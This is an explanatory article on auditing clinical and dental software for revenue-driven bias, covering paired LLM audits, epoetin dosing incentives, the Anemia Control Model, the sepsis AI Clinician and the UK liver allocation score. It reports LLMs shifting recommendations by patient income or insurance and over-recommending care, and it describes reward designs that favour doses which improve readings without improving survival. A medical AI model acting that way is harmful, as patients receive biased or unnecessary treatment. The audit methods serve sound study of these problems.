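No published study appears to have shown that a surgical, procedural or dental AI in use tilts its recommendations towards revenue. Dentistry gives more reason for suspicion than other fields because companies advertise what their software will earn. Overjet, whose product marks signs of disease on dental X-rays, advertises a typical 25% increase in case acceptance (how often patients agree to proposed treatment), $44,000 a month in "care opportunities" and an 18-fold return on investment. It also quotes a dentist who reports a 20-fold increase in revenue from crowns. Its competitor Pearl advertises that its *Practice Intelligence* product.finds an average of $31,000 a month per practice in previously undetected treatment opportunities. Dentistry33 reports that DECA Dental Group is introducing Pearl's software at clinics in nine states after a pilot that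 improved case acceptance and brought a significant early return.

These figures show that the companies sell the software partly as a way for practices to earn more, but not that it exaggerates disease, since finding real decay that dentists had missed would also raise income. Practices also don't bill for everything the software highlights. One small practice that Overjet quotes gained a little over $200,000 in a year, well short of $528,000, the yearly total at $44,000 a month.

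Pearl has answered the charge of upselling by discussing a patient whose dentists disagreed about treatment. The company points out that the dentists accepted what its software had found on the X-ray and differed only over what to do about it. This is some evidence of the software's accuracy in reading X-rays, but dentists have the most discretion, and earn their money, when they move from a finding to a treatment. In a survey described in the American Dental Association's *HPI Perspectives*, 82.6% of dentists did not plan to use AI for treatment recommendations, and their worries included errors that lead to overtreatment.

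Pearl's platform combines X-ray analysis with a practice's management records, so an auditor could submit the same X-ray with different insurance details and see whether the suggested treatments change. Software that analyzes only the X-ray would pass that test even if its maker had set it to flag every faint shadow. Detecting that would require independent dentists to read a random sample of X-rays without knowing what the software had marked, as in a blinded re-review of an insurer's refusals.

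### Writing the pairs

For surgery, the auditor starts with borderline patients. One example is a 58-year-old with a narrowed spinal canal, eight months of leg pain and some relief from physiotherapy. The system must recommend either an operation now or three more months without one. The hospital earns $2,000 from the operation in one version of the case and $6,000 in the other. The symptoms, the scan, the patient's age and the patient's own bill are identically worded in both.

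The auditor can vary the type of insurance, the patient's ability to pay or the fee, and each has a drawback. Insurance type appears in real records, but it also hints at other things about the patient. Ability to pay mixes the hospital's gain with the patient's own interests, because an operation can financially ruin someone who has to pay for it. A stated fee isolates the operator's gain, but it is unusual in a medical record and might make the model more careful. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, suspected that an explicit race label might prompt a guarded answer, so they also ran versions in which only the patient's name suggested race. A payment audit could likewise include some versions that state the fee and others that only name an insurer known to pay well.

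Each version should go to the system in a fresh session, so that it can't compare the two and make its answers match. The auditor randomises which version goes first, in case the system changes during the test, and which treatment the question lists first, because order alone can affect the answer. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, asked seven LLMs to choose among five invented family doctors and found that the models picked a doctor 6.2 percentage points less often when that doctor appeared last instead of first.

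The test also needs cases in which the answer should change, because a system that ignored everything added to a case would look fair. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) included this check in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, a study of how urgently LLMs rate children arriving at an emergency department. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the most stable model they tested gave a more urgent rating every time. For the back patient, the auditor could add a sudden loss of bladder control, which usually calls for urgent surgery.

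### Counting the switches

Suppose the auditor writes 500 pairs and gets these results.

| | Surgery at the lower fee | No surgery at the lower fee |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery at the higher fee | 210 | 40 |
| No surgery at the higher fee | 15 | 235 |

The system gives the same answer to both versions in 445 pairs. In 40 pairs it recommends surgery only at the higher fee, and in 15 only at the lower one. Overall, it recommends surgery to 50% of patients at the higher fee and 45% at the lower one, a difference of 5 percentage points.

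McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues applied to loan decisions, measures how far the switches depart from an even split:

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 11.4 about once in 1,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the tilt is about 2 to 8 points.

Pairing lets the auditor detect a difference this small. If the auditor had assigned the higher fee to 500 patients and the lower fee to a different 500, the difference between rates of 50% and 45% would not have been statistically significant, because chance differences between the two groups could easily produce a gap that large.

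The 500 pairs must come from 500 different patients. Running 50 patients ten times each gives a better estimate of how the system treats those 50, but little evidence of how it treats anyone else. For this reason, Young and Matthews averaged the repeated answers for each case before testing. They also point out that with only six cases, the smallest p-value (the probability of so large an imbalance by chance) their test could give was 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correction for several comparisons.

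The choice of patients also affects the size of the result. If the auditor selects only borderline patients, and they make up a fifth of the hospital's caseload, a 5-point tilt in the test could mean a tilt of about 1 point across the hospital, which is still one extra operation per 100 patients.

### Measuring the noise floor

An LLM can change its answer when nothing in the case has changed, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. The noise floor is how often this happens. To measure it, the auditor runs the identical case several times and compares every run with every other. If the system recommends surgery in *k* of *R* runs, the share of these comparisons that disagree is

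k(R − k) / [R(R − 1) / 2]

If the model recommends surgery in seven of ten runs for the same patient, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 47%. No pairs disagree if it recommends surgery in all ten. The noise floor is the average disagreement rate across patients.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models disagreed with themselves on six decisions about each of 16 invented patients. Their main model did so in 8.7% of comparisons overall, 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with a controlled drug, a question the researchers had left vague. Across six models this rate, the instability floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends. An auditor therefore can't assume that a floor measured on one model or decision applies to another.

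With a noise floor of 8.7%, an auditor who sent 500 identical pairs would expect about 44 switches. The worked example had 55, which is not many more, so the count is weak evidence that the fee matters. The direction of the switches is better evidence, since noise should not favour the higher fee.

A low number of switches is no proof of fairness either. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

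expected switch rate = average noise floor of the two versions + δ²

where δ is the change in the probability of recommending surgery, and δ² is averaged over patients. If the higher fee raises every patient's probability by 5 points, δ² is 0.0025, which adds about one switch in 500 pairs. Nobody would notice it in the total. McNemar's test can still detect the tilt, because about 25 more pairs would switch towards the higher fee than away from it. It can miss tilts that cancel out, however, such as a fee that pushes the system towards back surgery and away from knee surgery, so the auditor should also examine each operation separately.

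The floor also determines how many pairs the audit needs. If 11% of pairs switch, about 340 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of 5 points. If 24% switch, as they would with the noisiest of the six models, the audit needs about 750 pairs.

Auditors can reduce the noise, but doing so changes what they are testing. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of an LLM's word choices) to zero removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model they reached over the internet still gave inconsistent answers. Taking the majority of five answers reduced the main model's noise floor by 39%. An audit should test single answers at the ordinary temperature if that is what patients will receive.

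Repeating a case doesn't show how a system reacts to harmless extra text. In Aljohani and colleagues' study, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave identical ratings across five runs. When the researchers added one line about insurance, income, neighbourhood or housing, the model changed its rating 57% of the time. Adding any line, whatever its content, may have caused some of those changes. An auditor can estimate this effect by adding an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's appointment number, and counting how often the rating changes.

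### Income, insurance and fees

The best-known paired audit in medicine found that LLMs recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. In the study, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, published by Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the main differences remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and that clinical guidelines did not justify their size.

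*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier version of the study, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The models chose between four options, from no further tests (scored 0) to advanced imaging (scored 3). Calling the patient high-income raised the average score of one model, Qwen-2-72B, by 0.22, equivalent to moving about one patient in five up a step. Only four of the nine models showed significant differences in testing for any of the 23 labels.

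Nobody in the experiment stood to earn anything from this pattern, although a hospital that sold scans to people who could afford them would. The models probably learned it from text about a health system in which richer patients get more scans. The results are therefore good evidence that a sign of wealth can change a recommendation, but not that a hospital or developer arranged for it to do so.

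Insurance has less consistent effects. Aljohani and colleagues took 352 real visits by children to an emergency department and added a line saying that the child had either commercial insurance or no insurance. The table shows how many children's ratings changed from the original in one model, before and after the researchers trained it further on triage cases.

| Model and added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Net change |
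|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, insured | 65 | 5 | 60 less urgent |
| Original model, uninsured | 51 | 18 | 33 less urgent |
| Further trained, insured | 27 | 3 | 24 less urgent |
| Further trained, uninsured | 14 | 6 | 8 less urgent |

The original model moved insured children further towards the back of the queue than uninsured ones, the opposite of what a hospital chasing revenue would want. An auditor who counted only changes would have missed this, because the model changed 70 ratings for insured children and 69 for uninsured ones. Both lines also made the ratings less urgent overall, which is another reason to compare the two labelled versions with each other instead of with an unlabelled original. The researchers had told the models to disregard insurance, so the instruction did not fully work. Instructions had mixed success in Omar's study too, where they reduced bias in 67% of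 GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

Other evidence on insurance is thin. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese LLMs, measured how often a model's top three diagnoses included the one experts preferred. Changing a patient detail shifted this rate by more than 10 percentage points in 16 prompts, but the detail was insurance status in only two of them. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit, based on patients' outcomes, that found harmful changes from homelessness and psychiatric history but none from insurance.

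Gillani and Baig came closer to measuring how LLMs weigh money in medical recommendations. They invented family doctors, gave each a random fee, patient rating, number of reviews and several other features, and had seven LLMs make 40,068 choices among them. Raising the fee for a visit from $90 to $190 lowered a doctor's chance of being chosen by 20.0 percentage points, while raising the patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased it by 31.4 points. The higher rating therefore offset a fee increase of about $157 a visit. An auditor can calculate this exchange rate in the same way as λ.

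The patient pays the fee in this experiment, so avoiding expensive doctors is good advice, especially for uninsured patients, for whom the models penalised high fees most. An auditor could use the same design to look for a conflict of interest. If a booking company took a percentage of each fee, the auditor could check whether its assistant penalised high fees less than the same model did elsewhere. Six of the seven models were small ones that anyone can download. In a pilot, four newer Claude models also preferred cheaper doctors, choosing those who charged $90 about 35% of the time and those who charged $190 between 5% and 8% of the time, but each model made only 50 choices.

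None of these experiments varied how much a hospital earns from an operation. Tests with advertisements and operators' instructions come closer to doing this, but for surgery, the evidence so far shows only that LLMs respond to details about money.

### Audits that found no tilt, or too much care

Young and Matthews's pain study is an example of a careful negative result. The researchers varied patients' race and sex, not payment, and tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 50 cases written by a clinician and six they wrote themselves. Of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and any of these could have looked like a discovery if published alone. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the clinician's cases, changing the patient's identity altered pain ratings by less than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

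The opioid results are less reassuring. In 68 of 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases, the data could not rule out a difference of 5 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. A study of this size could therefore miss a payment tilt as large as the one in the worked example.

Recommendations differed far more between models than between patients. For the same white male patient, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. One DeepSeek model also offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often when it reasoned before answering. A hospital that wanted more operations could choose a model that already recommended surgery often, and that model could still pass the audit by treating both patients in each pair the same.

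LLMs may lean towards more care even when nobody has a stake in it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how five LLMs and ten doctors judged whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. This did not always protect patients who needed care, because DeepSeek-R1-32B often missed necessary care as well as recommending unnecessary care. The comparison somewhat favours the doctors, since the majority view of three doctors defined the right answer.

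This study offers an innocent explanation for hospital software that recommends more surgery than the hospital's surgeons would. Patients would have unnecessary operations whatever the cause, but to attribute them to a money motive, an auditor would need to show that the excess grows with the payment, or that the hospital knew about the excess and chose the software because of it.

### Where a paired test can mislead

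Insurance status can be clinically relevant. An uninsured patient may have gone years without a check-up and may be unable to pay for physiotherapy after an operation, and a surgeon could reasonably take both into account. The auditor can partly control for this by stating in both versions that the patient has had the same check-ups and has the same rehabilitation arranged. The auditor should also keep the patient's own bill constant while changing what the hospital earns. Otherwise, the test can't distinguish a system that spares patients a ruinous expense from one that protects an insurer's budget.

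Doctors can help decide whether a change in the software's answer is justified. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote cases to alter the patient's gender or tone, then had doctors judge both the originals and the rewritten versions, with no doctor seeing two versions of the same case. Where the doctors' majority view stayed the same, their accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average after the rewriting, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. An auditor could do the same with payment. But surgeons respond to payment too, so if their answers changed along with the software's, that would not show that the change was medically justified.

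Written cases are also tidier than medical records. GPT-OSS-120B kept its rating in 72% of tests when Aljohani and colleagues added a social or financial detail to cases from a triage handbook, but in only 43% when they added one to real visits. An audit based on textbook patients could make a system look more consistent than it is. Invented cases can also contain the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score, and two of their four models repeated it every time. Those answers could not have shown a bias, so the researchers removed the score.

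Real records with the payment details altered would be a better test, preferably run through the hospital's own installation of the software. The same LLM may behave differently there, because the hospital adds instructions and decides which parts of the record the model receives. If the software never receives the payment details, changing them can't affect its answer.

Testing with only one prompt wording can also mislead. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues) tested six LLMs on 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, varying the claimant's recorded gender and whether the prompt included a name and a description of the accident. No model treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt included all the information, but three showed differences with other combinations. When the prompt included the claimant's name, GPT-4o suggested $128 to $288 more for people whose gender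 was not specified. Without the name, that difference disappeared and GPT-4o favoured non-binary claimants over men.

Spinal surgery is very different from car claims, but a payment effect there could also depend on wording. The auditor should choose several wordings before seeing any results, include the one the hospital uses, and report the results for all of them. Trying many wordings and publishing only the most damning result would be as misleading as testing only one. The auditor should also repeat the audit when the software changes, because an update could make a system better or worse. Huang and colleagues found seven significant differences in GPT-4o and only one in its successor, GPT-5.

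## Drug dosing in dialysis and intensive care

Doses can reveal a financial bias that yes-or-no decisions would hide. A small λ changes a yes-or-no answer only for borderline patients, but a dose can take any value, so the same λ can raise every patient's dose slightly. A doctor could defend each dose on its own, because patients need different amounts, but the average across thousands of patients would still be too high.

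The best-documented case involves epoetin, a drug for anaemia (a shortage of red blood cells). Most people whose kidneys have failed are anaemic, because healthy kidneys make a hormone that stimulates red cell production. Epoetin is a manufactured version of that hormone, and US clinics inject it during dialysis sessions, usually three a week, in which a machine filters the patient's blood. Too little epoetin leaves patients tired and more likely to need a transfusion, while too much raises their risk of heart attack and death. Doctors and clinic staff, not AI, made the dosing decisions described below, often by following written protocols. These decisions are useful to an auditor of software because the records contain the dose, the patient's condition and the payment.

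### Doses when each unit earned a profit

Before 2011, Medicare paid clinics a fixed fee for each dialysis session and a separate amount for each unit of epoetin. *Measuring Clinical Effectiveness in Practice* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the drug accounted for up to 25% of revenue and up to 40% of profits at DaVita, the largest dialysis chain.

In April 2007 Mae Thamer and colleagues published a comparison of clinics in JAMA, using the records of 159,522 Medicare patients from late 2004, according to Patient Care Online. For-profit chains gave an average of 20,838 units a week and hospital-based centres 16,188, as HealthDay's *Some Dialysis Centers Overtreat Anemia* (2007) reports, and for-profit clinics gave about 3,300 units a week more than non-profit ones. Medicare then paid $10 per 1,000 units, so this last difference came to about $1,700 a year per patient.

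The clinics denied that money influenced their dosing. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Dialysis chains profit from higher Epogen use*, doses may also have been high because kidney specialists often left the decision to clinic staff, who did not tailor it to the patient. Hospital-based centres are a poor comparison for the chains because, as *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* notes, they are small, treat sicker patients and use more of a longer-acting rival drug that the paper's figures leave out. Comparing chains with each other is fairer. The largest non-profit chain gave the lowest average dose, though its doctors may simply have been more cautious.

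### Estimating the effect of profit on the dose

An auditor with individual records can separate the patient's condition from the payment by fitting a regression:

dose = a + b × red cell level + c × other patient details + d × profit per unit + error

If *d* is zero, patients with the same clinical details get the same dose however profitable the drug is.

In *Optimal Contracting with Altruistic Agents*, Gaynor, Mehta and Richards-Shubik (2022) fitted a regression of this kind to 919,745 monthly claims from 2008 and 2009. To be paid for epoetin, clinics had to report each patient's haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. Medicare changed the price it paid slightly almost every quarter. Among patients with a mid-range haematocrit, each extra percentage point was associated with 6,320 fewer units of epoetin a month. Each extra dollar of profit per 1,000 units was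 associated with 6,390 more, about a tenth of the average monthly dose of 63,000 units.

The researchers then worked out how much clinics cared about money. They assumed that a clinic chooses the dose that maximises α × health + profit, where α is the weight it puts on the patient's health. (λ is therefore 1/α.) If health falls off with the square of the distance from the best haematocrit, the solution is

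chosen dose = healthiest dose + profit per unit / (α × δ²)

where δ is the rise in haematocrit from 1,000 units. For the middle group δ was 0.158 points and the median clinic's α was 18.4. A profit of $1 per 1,000 units therefore adds 1 / (18.4 × 0.158²) = 2.18 thousand units, which is 3.9% more than the 56,300 units that would be best for a typical patient. The average response of 6,390 units is about three times as large, because some clinics respond to money far more strongly than the median one.

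Nobody reading a single chart would notice an extra 2,180 units, because monthly doses have a standard deviation of 61,700. An auditor comparing average doses at more and less profitable clinics would need about 12,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for haematocrit would reduce that number.

The estimate's weak point is how little the price varied. It ranged only from $8.96 to $9.62 and was the same nationwide, so two years of data contain just eight quarterly prices. Once the regression controls for year and season, three independent pieces of price variation remain. Other national changes in the same quarters could distort the result, however many patients the data include.

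Regressions on treatment records can get even the direction of an effect wrong. When Eliason and colleagues compared patients directly, those on more epoetin had less haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells, because doctors give more of the drug to anaemic patients. The researchers used altitude to separate the drug's effect from doctors' dosing choices. People who live higher up need less epoetin, so the 2011 payment reform changed their doses less. Comparing how doses and haemoglobin levels changed at different altitudes showed that each extra 1,000 units a month raised haemoglobin by about 0.02 grams per decilitre (g/dL).

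A single standard dose of epoetin would be a poor benchmark for evidence-based dosing. In *Patient Heterogeneity and Treatment Choices*, a later version of the same study, League, Eliason and colleagues found that patients respond very differently to the drug. They estimate that patients would be considerably worse off if clinics ignored those differences, as some Medicare guidelines require.

### What happened when the profit disappeared

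In January 2011 Medicare began paying one fixed amount per session that covered epoetin and other injected drugs, so each unit now cost the clinic money. Eliason and colleagues found that the average monthly epoetin dose fell 49.4% from its peak. For-profit clinics and large chains cut their doses more than other clinics did. This is consistent with profit having inflated their doses, but they had also started with higher doses and so had more room to cut.

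The fall was smaller than Gaynor and colleagues' slope predicts. Medicare's separate payment had averaged $9.26 per 1,000 units. Multiplying this by the slope gives a fall of about 59,000 units a month, which would nearly have ended the use of epoetin. A slope estimated from price changes of a few cents does not hold when the whole payment disappears.

Safety evidence was also pushing doses down. Trials published in 1998 and 2006 linked high blood-count targets to heart attacks and deaths, and in March 2007 the US drug regulator, the FDA, added its most serious type of warning to the label. In June 2011, five months into the new payment system, the FDA removed the recommended haemoglobin range of 10 to 12 g/dL and told doctors to use the lowest dose that reduces the need for transfusions. A comparison of 2010 with 2012 therefore reflects both the payment change and the change in safety guidance.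 MedPAC (2012), which advises Congress on Medicare, named both as possible reasons for the decline.

Eliason and colleagues argue that the label change explains little of the fall in doses. The steep fall began in late 2010, about eight months before the label changed. *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* found that doses fell only 7% after the 2007 warning, when the payment stayed the same. Other injected drugs with no new warning followed a similar pattern in 2011. Epoetin use dropped sharply again in mid-2011, but only at one large chain, which was then renegotiating its contract with the manufacturer. The FDA's new label applied to every clinic, so it can't easily account for a drop at one chain.

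The early start is a problem for the financial explanation too. *Trends in anemia management in US hemodialysis patients 2004–2010* found that doses for patients in their first 18 months of dialysis fell by 30% to 36% during 2010, when clinics still earned a profit on every unit. A clinic that cared only about money would have kept its doses high until 31 December. In the Government Accountability Office's timeline, as described by the drug industry publication Pink Sheet (2012), use drifted down after Medicare proposed the new system in 2009 and fell sharply once it published the final rule in the third quarter of 2010. Clinics may have changed their protocols early because adjusting doses for thousands of patients takes months. Growing safety concerns could also have contributed.

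A better comparison is between clinics that moved to the new payment system at different speeds. In 2011, they could switch completely or phase it in, starting with a quarter of their payments. *Comparative changes in treatment practices and clinical outcomes* found that doses fell in both groups but fell more in the clinics that switched completely. Both groups had seen the same safety warnings, so the difference suggests that payment affected dosing. But the clinics chose their own group, and only 12 of those studied at the start chose to phase in the new system.

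Lower doses had drawbacks as well as benefits. *Effects of the prospective payment system on anemia management* reports that the share of patients with haemoglobin below 10 g/dL rose from 9.4% to 18.2% at the median clinic between 2009 and 2011. Transfusions also increased. But Eliason and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in epoetin raises deaths by 0.4%, which suggests that the old doses were harming people. Their estimate was barely statistically significant, and an earlier study they cite found no significant change in deaths after the reform.

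Dosing software, like surgical software, can inherit the effect of payment from its training records, so the dates of those records matter. Epoetin was profitable for American clinics in 2009 but an expense in 2012, and a model trained on either year's records would copy doses set under that year's incentive.

### Fresenius's Anemia Control Model

Fresenius Medical Care, which runs dialysis clinics in many countries, developed the Anemia Control Model, software that recommends doses of epoetin-type drugs and iron. Keeping patients' haemoglobin in the target range by hand is difficult. *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* cites findings that only 45% to 65% of dialysis patients consistently stay in range. *Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response* (Barbieri, Bolzoni and colleagues, 2016) describes a Fresenius model that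 forecasts a patient's haemoglobin three months ahead from the doses given. The Anemia Control Model's recommended doses are meant to bring haemoglobin to about 11 g/dL with as little of the drugs as possible, and it recommends stopping the epoetin-type drug at 13 g/dL. A doctor accepts or rejects each recommendation.

*Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence* reports that more than 100 dialysis centres have adopted the dosing tool since 2013, and that observational studies link it to a 25% reduction in drug use. Under a fixed payment like Medicare's, a company that owns clinics would keep that saving. In Germany, insurers pay for the drug separately, so the saving goes to them.

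An auditor should look at both ends of the blood-count range, because a fall in doses alone doesn't show whether such a tool is protecting patients or saving its owner money. Matching doses to patients more accurately will reduce both overdosing and severe anaemia, whereas simply giving less will reduce overdosing but increase severe anaemia.

*Health-economic evaluation of an AI-powered decision support system for anemia management* (Gandjour, Apel and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study that allows this check. The study covered 57,382 patients at Fresenius clinics in ten European countries from 2013 to 2019, and matched each month of treatment under the software with three similar months at clinics without it. The table shows how often two problems occurred at the comparison clinics and how much less often they occurred under the software.

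| Comparison clinics | Drug given with haemoglobin above 12 | Haemoglobin below 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70% of patients on target | 10.8% of months (software 63% lower) | 4.9% of months (software 59% lower) |
| 70–80% on target | 8.2% (51% lower) | 3.2% (36% lower) |
| Over 80% on target | 6.0% (34% lower) | 2.2% (6% lower) |

Both problems became rarer, which is good evidence against a crude bias towards giving less of the drug. In American clinics after 2011, by contrast, doses fell and the share of patients with haemoglobin below 10 g/dL doubled. However, the software's advantage over the best clinics on severe anaemia was small enough to be due to chance.

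A second study matched 3,900 patients and found a 17% lower risk of hospitalization with the software, but no significant difference in deaths. It counted only patients whose doctors consistently followed the software's suggestions. Doctors probably accept suggestions more readily for stable patients, who are less likely to need hospital care, and matching can correct only for recorded differences. Fresenius employees also co-wrote the 2025 evaluation, and both studies used the company's own clinics.

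These checks could miss a subtler bias. If the software aimed for 10.3 g/dL in every patient, nearly all of them would count as on target while the clinics saved money on the drug. An auditor should therefore compare the average with the stated aim of 11, since unbiased errors should fall about equally above and below it. A paired test could also compare the settings used in a country where the clinic pays for the drug with those used in a country where an insurer pays.

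### The sepsis "AI Clinician"

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has no treatment target comparable to the blood count used in the Anemia Control Model. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to use. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, an influential early attempt to learn the doses from hospital records by reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest reward. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) explains the method in more detail.

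The system sorts patients into 750 states according to their measurements, and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes. It makes a new choice every four hours. The reward comes at the end, and is positive if the patient is alive after 90 days and negative if not. The system works backwards from those results to give each dose in each state a value:

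value of a dose = reward now + γ × expected value of the patient's next state

The constant γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. In every state, the software recommends the dose with the highest value. It learns only from what happened after doctors' past choices.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that 10.7% of patients received vasopressors in the first two hours after sepsis began, but 14.1% would have if doctors had followed the AI Clinician.

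Critics worried most about the sickest patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 argument that methods of this type may learn dangerous treatments for them. Most very sick patients get the usual treatment and many die, so its estimated value is reliably low. A few get unusual treatments, and some of these small groups do well by luck. Suppose that 40% of patients in a state survive whatever the dose, and that doctors have tried ten unusual doses on ten patients each. The chance that at least half the patients on a given unusual dose survive is 37%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten doses is 99%. Software that picks the dose with the highest average survival will almost certainly recommend an unusual dose that is no better than the usual one and, in a real hospital, might be much worse. A bias towards rare doses can therefore come from chance,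 without any financial motive.

### How the reward moves the dose

Changing the reward can change the recommendation even when the medical evidence stays the same. In this invented example, a patient could receive one of three vasopressor doses.

| Dose | Alive on leaving intensive care | Alive at 90 days | Cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78% | 70% | $2,000 |
| Medium | 81% | 72% | $5,000 |
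| High | 84% | 69% | $9,000 |

A system rewarded for 90-day survival recommends the medium dose. One rewarded for survival until the patient leaves intensive care recommends the high dose, which postpones some deaths without preventing them. If the designer rewards 90-day survival but subtracts one percentage point per $1,000 of cost, the scores are 68, 67 and 60, and the system recommends the low dose. It does so for any λ above two-thirds of a point per $1,000. None of these systems would look reckless, because 90-day survival differs by at most four points across the three doses.

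Ninety-day survival is an incomplete target. An AI scored on it gets full credit when a patient survives but needs dialysis permanently, and no credit when a patient dies on day 89 or when it spares a dying patient further treatment.

Developers sometimes add smaller rewards during treatment, because it is hard to tell from a single result after 90 days which of many doses helped. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) tried rewarding each four-hour fall in a mortality index, a score of how likely the patient is to die. If every period counted equally, these rewards would add up to the difference between the first and last scores, and the scores in between would not matter. When later rewards count for less, the system gains by improving the score sooner, which can favour a dose that quickly makes the patient's readings look better. An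 auditor who can't see the reward could check whether the recommended doses improve the next set of readings more than they improve survival.

### Why past records are a fragile test

Developers usually want to know how a dosing policy would perform before any patient receives it. They estimate this from past records, a method known as off-policy evaluation. One common version, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the software would have done. The weight is a product over all the decisions:

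weight = product of (chance the software picks the dose given ÷ chance the doctor picks it)

Multiplying across decisions quickly shrinks the useful data. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions. If doctors choose the software's dose 80% of the time, only 1.8% of patients get it at every step. If they agree half the time, fewer than one patient in 260,000 does. The estimate then depends on a few patients with very large weights. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which presents a successor called AI Clinician II, had to cap the weights at 10 billion. All three of its estimation methods favoured the new system over both doctors and the original. But all three used the same records, so if doctors were reacting to something the records leave out, such as a patient's colour or confusion, every method could be wrong in the same direction.

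A simpler argument for these systems is that patients do best when their doctors' doses are close to the software's, but a useless policy can produce the same pattern. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports this pattern and presents it as a sign that following the software could save lives. Suppose 5 of 100 mildly ill patients die after a low dose, and 40 of 100 severely ill patients die after a high dose. Software that recommends the low dose to everyone agrees with the doctors in the first group and disagrees with them in the second. It would look excellent because deaths are lower where the doctors agree with it, although following it would mean undertreating the patients who need treatment most.

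A graph may show that deaths rise the further treatment departs from the software's advice. An auditor can test whether this supports the advice by drawing the same graph for policies nobody would defend, such as giving no drugs or picking doses at random. If deaths also rise with distance from the no-drug policy, the graph is measuring how ill the patients were. Showing convincingly whether the advice helps would need a trial that randomly assigns similar patients to treatment with or without it.

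## The British liver allocation score and years of life

Since March 2018, the UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adult gets the first offer of a donated liver. The score is meant to identify the patient whose life the liver would extend the most. But it often ranks younger patients below equally ill older ones, and in its early years it rarely selected patients with liver cancer. Nobody seems to profit from these rankings. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that British transplant units do not compete financially, and that the UK judges the scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the waiting list. Measuring survival from the day of the operation would reward units for turning away the sickest patients.

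NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, applies the score to livers from donors who died of a brain injury. The score covers adults with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. When a donor died because their heart stopped, the liver normally goes to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. People with sudden liver failure and some other urgent cases come ahead of everyone on the scored list.

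### Two predictions and a subtraction

Each time a liver becomes available, NHSBT's computer calculates a score for every patient of a suitable blood group and weight:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Each prediction is the sum of the patient's chances of being alive on each day, so a day with an 80% chance of survival counts as 0.8 days. Neither prediction can exceed 1,826 days, or five years.

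The score originally used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor. These include the patient's age, type of liver disease, blood test results and any tumours, and the donor's age and cause of death.

The score is a statistical formula and, unlike the AI Clinician, does not come from trial-and-error learning. It starts from a baseline risk of death and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic. A 2021 methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, lists these factors, the number of patients they are based on and their margins of error. Publishing the method let outsiders test the score on hypothetical patients.

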